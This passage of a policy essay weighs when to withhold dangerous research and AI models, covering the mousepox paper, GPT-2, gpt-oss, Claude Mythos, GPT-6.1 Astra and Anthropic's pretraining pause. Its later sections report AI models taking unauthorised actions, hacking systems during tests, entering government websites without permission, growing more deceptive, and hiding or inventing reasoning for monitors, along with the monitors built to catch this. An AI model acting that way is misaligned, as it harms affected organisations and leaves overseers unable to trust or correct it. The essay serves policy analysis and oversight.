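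Sunstein defends a version of the principle based on option value. He adds that the loss must be serious as well as irreversible, because even losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible.

But Sunstein's main objection to the precautionary principle also applies to his own version, because every option may risk irreversible harm. Efforts to burn less fossil fuel, for example, may lead to more use of nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that anyone who took precautions against everything would have to forbid every possible step, including doing nothing. He is harsher about maximin. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions. One such condition is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then already recommend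 preventing them.

A paper on mousepox shows how the objection applies to secrets. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that they had added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus, and that the altered virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which kills about 30 per cent of those it infects, so the same change to smallpox might make the human vaccine less effective.

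Critics thought the result should have stayed unpublished. The Australian government decided that publication was safer, largely because another group might add a similar gene to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. According to Lewis and colleagues, some experts also thought the paper had helped security, because it showed that a vaccine alone was not enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs. Either publishing or withholding the result could have led to an irreversible catastrophe, so a rule against irreversible harm cannot settle the choice until someone compares the two.

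Lewis and colleagues think the worst case for mousepox would threaten civilisation, and that the mousepox paper would have given a determined attacker much more help than the sequence of botulinum toxin H. The arguments for disclosure therefore had to be stronger. They also say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it. This is right when the holder is unsure how dangerous the information is, but it doesn't follow when she is unsure whether other people already have it, because then silence may be the more dangerous mistake.

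*There is no core to precaution* argues in response to Gardiner that no single rule or formula can capture precaution. In its examples from navigation, careful people follow various practices that can't be ranked from weak to strong. Similarly, people who handle dangerous information can set review dates, consult outsiders and arrange backups without first agreeing on a theory of choice.

### Deciding in advance when to reopen the file

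Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommend choosing a plan that does reasonably well in many plausible futures and changing it as the future becomes clearer. Planners call such a plan robust and adaptive. The planner chooses a first step, lists signs that the plan is failing, and decides in advance what to do if they appear.

For a withheld result, the most useful signs are those that would change the decision. The chemist doesn't need to estimate q to the nearest per cent. At p = 0.15 and with an even chance of learning the truth, waiting stops being better once q passes about 0.43, so she needs to recognise evidence that a rival has become nearly as likely as not. Her laboratory might adopt a rule like this on the day it locks up the paper:

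| What happens | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|
| Two outside laboratories, given the method in confidence, find that an existing treatment works against it | Publishes within 60 days, unless the reviewer objects in writing |
| A test confirms the danger and no treatment works | Briefs health officials, keeps the paper secret and reviews it again in two years |
| A talk, preprint or patent reveals the main step | Warns defenders the same day and meets within a week to decide on release |
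| The equipment needed to misuse the method halves in price | Brings the next review forward to that month |
| Twelve months pass with none of these | Releases all or part of the paper, or records what it expects to learn in another year and from whom |

The rule names a reviewer, who should be neither the chemist nor the person who gets the blame if a release goes wrong. In the first case, the paper comes out unless someone acts to stop it. Changing the default in this way ended most of the wartime secrecy orders on patents within months.

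The case of toxin H showed that a condition for release is useful only if someone has the means and a reason to check it, so the confidential test comes first.

Cheaper equipment, the fourth case, could count for or against release. It might mean that the paper will soon be too dangerous to publish, or that rivals will soon find the method and defenders need a warning. The reviewer has to decide which risk is greater, but she will do so while she can still either release or withhold the paper.

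The twelve-month limit is there because some changes produce no visible sign. For example, a foreign weapons laboratory that finds the method will not announce it. At the deadline, the chemist also has to say what she is waiting for. If she can't name anything she expects to learn, s is close to 0, and she can't justify another year of waiting by what she might learn. She should then decide whether to publish the paper, share part of it or keep it secret for good. If she keeps it secret, she should have a reason that doesn't depend on changing her mind later, such as a likely loss far greater than any benefit.

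Writing the rule in advance would also have helped her keep her earlier plan. If she had committed in January to publishing after one clean year of study, she would have secured the 83 instead of continuing into a second year worth 67. But she would lose some freedom to respond to surprises. If she read in June about a new technique that makes her test unreliable, a rigid rule would still require her to publish.

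She can allow for this by letting the reviewer suspend the rule once, for a fixed number of months, after writing down what has changed since January. She already knew in January that the study had a 10 per cent chance of missing a real danger, so the reviewer could cite the new technique, which raises that chance, but not just the fear that the study missed something.

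## What delaying the release of AI capabilities has bought

An AI developer with a newly trained model is in much the same position as the chemist with her paper, except that it has more things to withhold. It can publish the model's weights, offer only hosted access, or reserve the model for its own staff. It can decide separately whether to explain how it built the model.

A thief has to copy a very large file to steal a model, and a rival has to pay for the computers to train an equivalent. But a finding about how to train a better model may be short enough to explain in a conversation, and researchers take it with them when they change jobs. Withholding a finding also delays everyone who would have built on it or noticed a mistake in it, whereas withholding a model mostly delays the people who would have used it.

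### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news, so it released only a small version. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the largest came out on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

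OpenAI had withheld the full-size GPT-2 model but described the method in a paper. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced the model, and two researchers from Brown University published their own full-size version that month.

Connor Leahy, a student, had earlier tried to copy OpenAI's model, using about 200 hours of work, 600 to 800 euros and free computing from Google. He disagreed with OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, but he announced his plan to release his copy a few weeks ahead and asked people to talk him out of it. An hour with OpenAI's staff did not change his mind, but a researcher from another organisation persuaded him by arguing that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous and that developers needed a habit of restraint before then. Leahy's copy turned out to be weaker than even the small version OpenAI had released, so withholding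 it made little practical difference. Still, he shared his reasoning before acting, as Bostrom and his co-authors recommend.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, that people found the model's writing convincing, and that software could detect about 95 per cent of it. The staged release was like the trial the chemist might run, except that it limited the size of the model instead of the number of users. That makes it a weaker test, because some harms may appear only with the larger model.

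OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model in 2019 probably prevented little harm, and for nine months it kept that version from researchers who wanted to study it. OpenAI did not know in February that the model was safe, though many commentators called the delay a publicity stunt. It also wanted researchers to get used to asking whether a model should be released. It had some success, at least with Connor Leahy, who decided not to release his attempted replication of GPT-2.

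### Claude in 2022, and research kept internal

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research because, by its own account, it did not want to speed up AI development. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available AI had narrowed.

Anthropic therefore released Claude because a rival had caught up, not because it had found Claude to be safe. In the chemist's terms, q had risen to 1 and there was nothing left to protect. The delay may have postponed by some months the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT, though nobody can measure this. Anthropic also lost the chance to be first. Amodei (2026), its chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead at many points for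 the sake of its mission.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to make very capable AI safe, withheld findings instead. In November 2018 it announced that most new results would stay internal unless someone specifically decided to release them. It worried that some results might help others build more powerful AI, and believed its researchers would think more freely without having to consider publication at every step. Two years later it said the research had largely failed and it was looking for other plans. Little of the withheld work seems to have come out since.

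It is hard to say what this secrecy achieved. If the results were as disappointing as MIRI thought, publishing them would not have helped anyone build anything dangerous, and could have helped other researchers avoid the same dead ends. The policy also made secrecy the default, as the wartime patent rules did.

### The postponed open weights of 2025

OpenAI planned to publish a new language model's weights in the summer of 2025, for the first time since GPT-2. It postponed the release in June and again on 11 July, the second time to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave irreversibility as a reason, saying that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. The company published two models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August.

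In the central test of what a capable wrongdoer could do with the weights, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer attacks, then compared it with other models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's best closed model at the time, on questions about the practical know-how of dangerous biology. The top models on these questions, open and closed, came within five points of a human expert's estimated score.

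Leading open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had about the same results. OpenAI concluded that its release might add a little to what people could already do in biology, and went ahead. This argument from marginal risk has the weakness that the *International AI Safety Report* pointed out.

Still, few delays fit the argument from irreversibility as well as this one. Publication was irreversible, the developer had a question whose answer could have changed its decision, and it found the answer within weeks. The public lost less than a month's use of the models.

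Zhang illustrates a limit of such tests by citing David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic admitted that after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state develop weapons of mass destruction.

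One-sided tests can still justify a delay. Suppose the chemist has a test that catches a dangerous paper 60 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If her paper passes, the chance of danger falls from 15 per cent to

$$\frac{0.15\times 0.4}{0.85+0.15\times 0.4}\approx 0.066$$

Releasing the paper next year is then worth about 48, so she should release it. The test only had to be good enough at catching danger, not prove the paper safe. A developer that insists on ruling out danger with tests that cannot do so will wait forever or abandon its own rule.

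### Mythos and the defenders' head start

By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Zhang cites it as an example of a developer withholding a model from the public entirely because of what it could do in computer attacks. Anthropic instead offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before others had a comparable tool.

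Safety may not have been the only reason for restricting Mythos. The model was large and expensive to run, and *AI #162: Visions of Mythos*, a newsletter post from that spring, says this cost was plausibly holding up a wider release, though it adds that a company can always charge more and see who pays. If a developer doesn't have enough computers to serve everyone who wants a model, it gives up less by restricting the model than the demand suggests.

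The restriction kept from the public a capability that it could not easily get elsewhere. Public models missed most of the Mythos-linked flaws in the rediscovery experiment, so the selected defenders had an advantage for a while.

The head start lasted about two months, until the release of Fable 5. *AI #172: The First Fable*, from the same newsletter, reported that this gave the public a model of the same class, with safeguards. The median software fix takes more than three months, so more than half the flaws that a partner reported on the first day would probably still have been open when Fable 5 came out. At Commey's baseline rates, a two-month head start has about a 31 per cent chance of being long enough.

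That figure is too pessimistic if the public version's safeguards hold, because attackers would not get the full capability when the delay ends. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a business analyst's commentary, accepts that the cautious roll-out was justified but objects that people can get around safeguards, as somebody apparently did soon after the release. The government ordered the shutdown because of this weakness. The two months therefore gave defenders time to start the repairs, and hosted access let Anthropic respond when the safeguards failed.

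### The model that failed its tests

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model taking unauthorised actions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models. Jackson says OpenAI cancelled a release planned for October, whereas Beaumont calls the decision a delay.

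A developer can withdraw a hosted model, so the argument from irreversibility is weaker here than it was for gpt-oss. OpenAI could have released the model in October and switched it off in November. But customers give such models access to their files and accounts, and withdrawing a model does not restore company records it has already deleted. If the model also misreports what it has done, it may go on causing damage for some time before anyone notices.

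Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that people debated OpenAI's decision to halt the model's rollout. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of comments for journalists, he said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders, including those who agreed with the delay, therefore could not work out whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

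Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, in the same collection, warned that a developer can train a model until it passes the tests it failed, without removing whatever made it misbehave. The delay is then wasted, because the tests no longer measure the danger. A developer that plans to retrain a model needs to keep some tests out of the retraining.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The paragraph of Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) is about training a model that does not yet exist, although Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier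 model to address security*, described the postponement as a delay to a model's release.

The difference matters because nobody can steal or misuse a model before its developer has trained it. A developer that trains a model first and then withholds it has to guard the weights and supervise its own staff's use of them for as long as the delay lasts. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the security around the new model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. It said no incident had caused the delay.

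The essay also describes two decisions about models Anthropic already had. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches, because the software that screens for misuse was not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing and improved monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, distinguishes the pretraining delay from the paused releases.

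Anthropic gave a different condition for ending each of the longer delays. It is delaying general releases until the screening software improves, and pretraining until January, or longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Neither condition includes a threshold, so an outsider will find it hard to tell in January whether Anthropic has met its standard or lowered it. The chemist's review rule was stricter because it listed in advance the decision that would follow from each result.

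These delays also depend less on learning than the chemist's does. Anthropic already believed that its security and screening needed work, and it was waiting until it had done that work. The closest comparison is the software maker who knows about a flaw and needs time to fix it. Suppose the chemist's institute could spend six weeks on a defence that cut the harm from a dangerous paper by a quarter, from 400 to 300. At a 15 per cent chance of danger, this reduces expected harm by 15. If waiting a year loses a fifth of the benefit, waiting six weeks loses about 2, so the chemist should wait even if she learns nothing in that time.

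Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One suspected that it had just finished pretraining some models and would use the time and computers for later stages of their training, as it would have anyway. Another answered that an insider would probably expose such a trick. A third pointed to sacrifices that are harder to fake, such as moving researchers to safety work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models.

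### How long a delay can last

The value of these delays depends on how soon others build something equivalent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had previously been six to ten months. Zhang cites an older estimate of six months to a year from the research group Epoch AI. In the newest estimate, from a November essay, Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

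The chemist's formula shows how the shorter gap affects the value of a delay. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish weights, and its numbers are the same as hers except that the loss from waiting less than a year is proportionately smaller. Suppose also that someone else is equally likely to release equivalent open weights at any time within the measured gap. The table gives q, the chance that this release happens before the delay ends, and the lowest chance of learning the truth (s) at which waiting is still better than publishing now.

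| Length of delay | q with a gap of 6–10 months | Lowest s | q with a gap of 4–7 months | Lowest s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0 | 3% | 0 | 3% |
| 3 months | 0 | 7% | 0 | 7% |
| 5 months | 0 | 12% | 0.33 | 18% |
| 6 months | 0 | 14% | 0.67 | 43% |
| 7 months | 0.25 | 22% | 1 | None |
| 9 months | 0.75 | 85% | 1 | None |

The change in the gap makes no difference to a delay of six weeks or three months. For a six-month delay to be worthwhile, though, the developer's chance of learning the truth now has to be three times as high, and a seven-month delay is pointless even if the developer is certain to learn it. The year of study that suited the chemist would be far too slow for this developer, which has to arrange its tests before it finishes the model or choose questions it can answer in weeks.

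The measured gap is only a rough guide to q because it starts on the day the closed model is released. If a developer finishes a model in January, releases it in April and sees an open-weight equivalent in September, the measured gap is five months, but the developer was ahead for eight. The gap could therefore have shrunk partly because companies now hold their models back for longer, in which case their rivals have sped up less than the smaller gap implies.

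Withholding a model may also slow rivals. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which they cannot do with a model that nobody outside the company can use. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks American companies have made such copying harder and that Chinese developers have started to fall behind as a result. If so, q is lower for a withheld model than for one the public can already query. It is also lower for a specialised ability, such as expertise in dangerous biology, if open-weight developers have matched only the general performance of closed models.

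A developer that wants to keep a capability, not just the weights, inside the company has to watch different rivals. Another American company may offer hosted access to an equivalent model within a few months, perhaps with weaker safeguards. A six-week delay is then a substantial part of the lead, as Amodei says, and the developer may have lost that lead by the time it is ready. But the rival can still monitor its users and withdraw the model, so the loss of control is much smaller than if someone published equivalent weights.

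### Models in use before release

An unreleased model can still do harm, unlike the chemist's paper in the safe, because its developer usually continues to test it, train it further and use it to write software and do research. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, came mainly from a model that OpenAI had not released. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had believed from the start that it was in a simulation, and continued to believe this despite evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

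OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the intrusion, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies then added automatic monitoring. OpenAI's system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape the test environment. According to Beaumont, OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models again in September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

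An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news site Axios. The article also says that researchers have seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or invent a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

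The chemist's calculation can take account of this. Suppose that during the year of waiting a dangerous model does a share k of the harm that it would have done if released. Waiting and learning is then worth

$$68 - 60k$$

At k = 0.1 this is 62, still far better than the 25 from immediate release. Immediate release is better than waiting only if k exceeds about 0.72. Risk inside the company is therefore a reason to use the model less while waiting, but seldom a reason to release it. A model that only a few testers can run, on computers cut off from the internet, has a much lower k than one that every employee uses all day.

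Anthropic has started waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei calls this an experiment, says the wait may get longer, and wants a law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The worry is that a model with a hidden fault could help build its successor and pass the fault on before anyone found it. Two weeks may be enough for tests that are ready to run, but the July incidents show that some faults appear only when a model is working on a real task.

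### Who should decide, and who gains

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their newest internal models. People inside both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public. Some employees also thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. These employees have seen models that outsiders have not, which is a good reason to listen to them. But we can't easily tell how many of their colleagues disagree, and the most worried employees may be the most willing to talk to a reporter.

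The case for keeping some models private predates this year's incidents. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology. They argue that rival states all have an interest in keeping AI that could help make weapons away from terrorists, and that governments should prioritize guarding model weights. This argument holds even if the developer learns nothing later. A developer that accepts it should say it is withholding the weights permanently.

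Hendrycks and colleagues do not think companies can solve the problem by pausing voluntarily. Amodei has moved closer to supporting a slowdown, arguing in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. But he still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

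Opponents of delay worry that it gives AI companies too much power. A company that keeps its best model to itself can use it for research, writing software and building the next model, while its customers and competitors have only weaker ones. The public cannot easily tell how far ahead the company is. Every week of delay adds to this advantage unless the company also limits its own use, which is an argument for rules like Anthropic's 14-day rule. Amodei acknowledges a related tension in his company's strategy, because he thinks a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

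Delay can also leave defenders without tools that attackers will soon have, as Commey's model shows. Project Glasswing partly addressed this by giving the AI model to organisations that its developer had chosen. Someone who maintains a small but widely used program alone in their spare time is less likely to be chosen. The developer could offer access for particular kinds of work, a compromise that The News International's article also mentions, but it would still have to decide who qualifies.

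A delay may also serve the company's own interests. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June 2026, within days of reportedly filing to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion. When it announced the six-week delay in November, its shares opened about 7 per cent higher. The rise is weak evidence about motive, because investors may have thought that a more careful company was less likely to cause a disaster, and Anthropic could not have been sure how they would react.

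Commey describes the underlying problem with a formula. A private laboratory chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\pi - \chi J$$

where π is its profit, J is the total expected harm to everyone, and χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory itself bears. Suppose a release would earn 10 and cause an expected harm of 60, of which the laboratory bears a tenth. It comes out 4 ahead and releases, although the public loses far more. But if restricted access is more profitable than open weights, the same laboratory will restrict a model that it ought to publish. The formula predicts mistakes in both directions, so a company's decision to delay is no better proof of public spirit than its decision to release.

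For this reason, several people who welcomed OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra did not want OpenAI to be the one to make it. Jackson argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Barez asked for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that governments should set enforceable limits, and that slowing down was not the point. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan in September that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and that companies should spend the extra time on preventive controls.

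Anthropic has let outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. They could check some of what a delay is meant to achieve, such as whether the screening software has improved and whether staff are respecting the limits on internal use. They could also report when a developer has stopped learning or repairing anything. But Anthropic invited them in, and it still decides whether to release.
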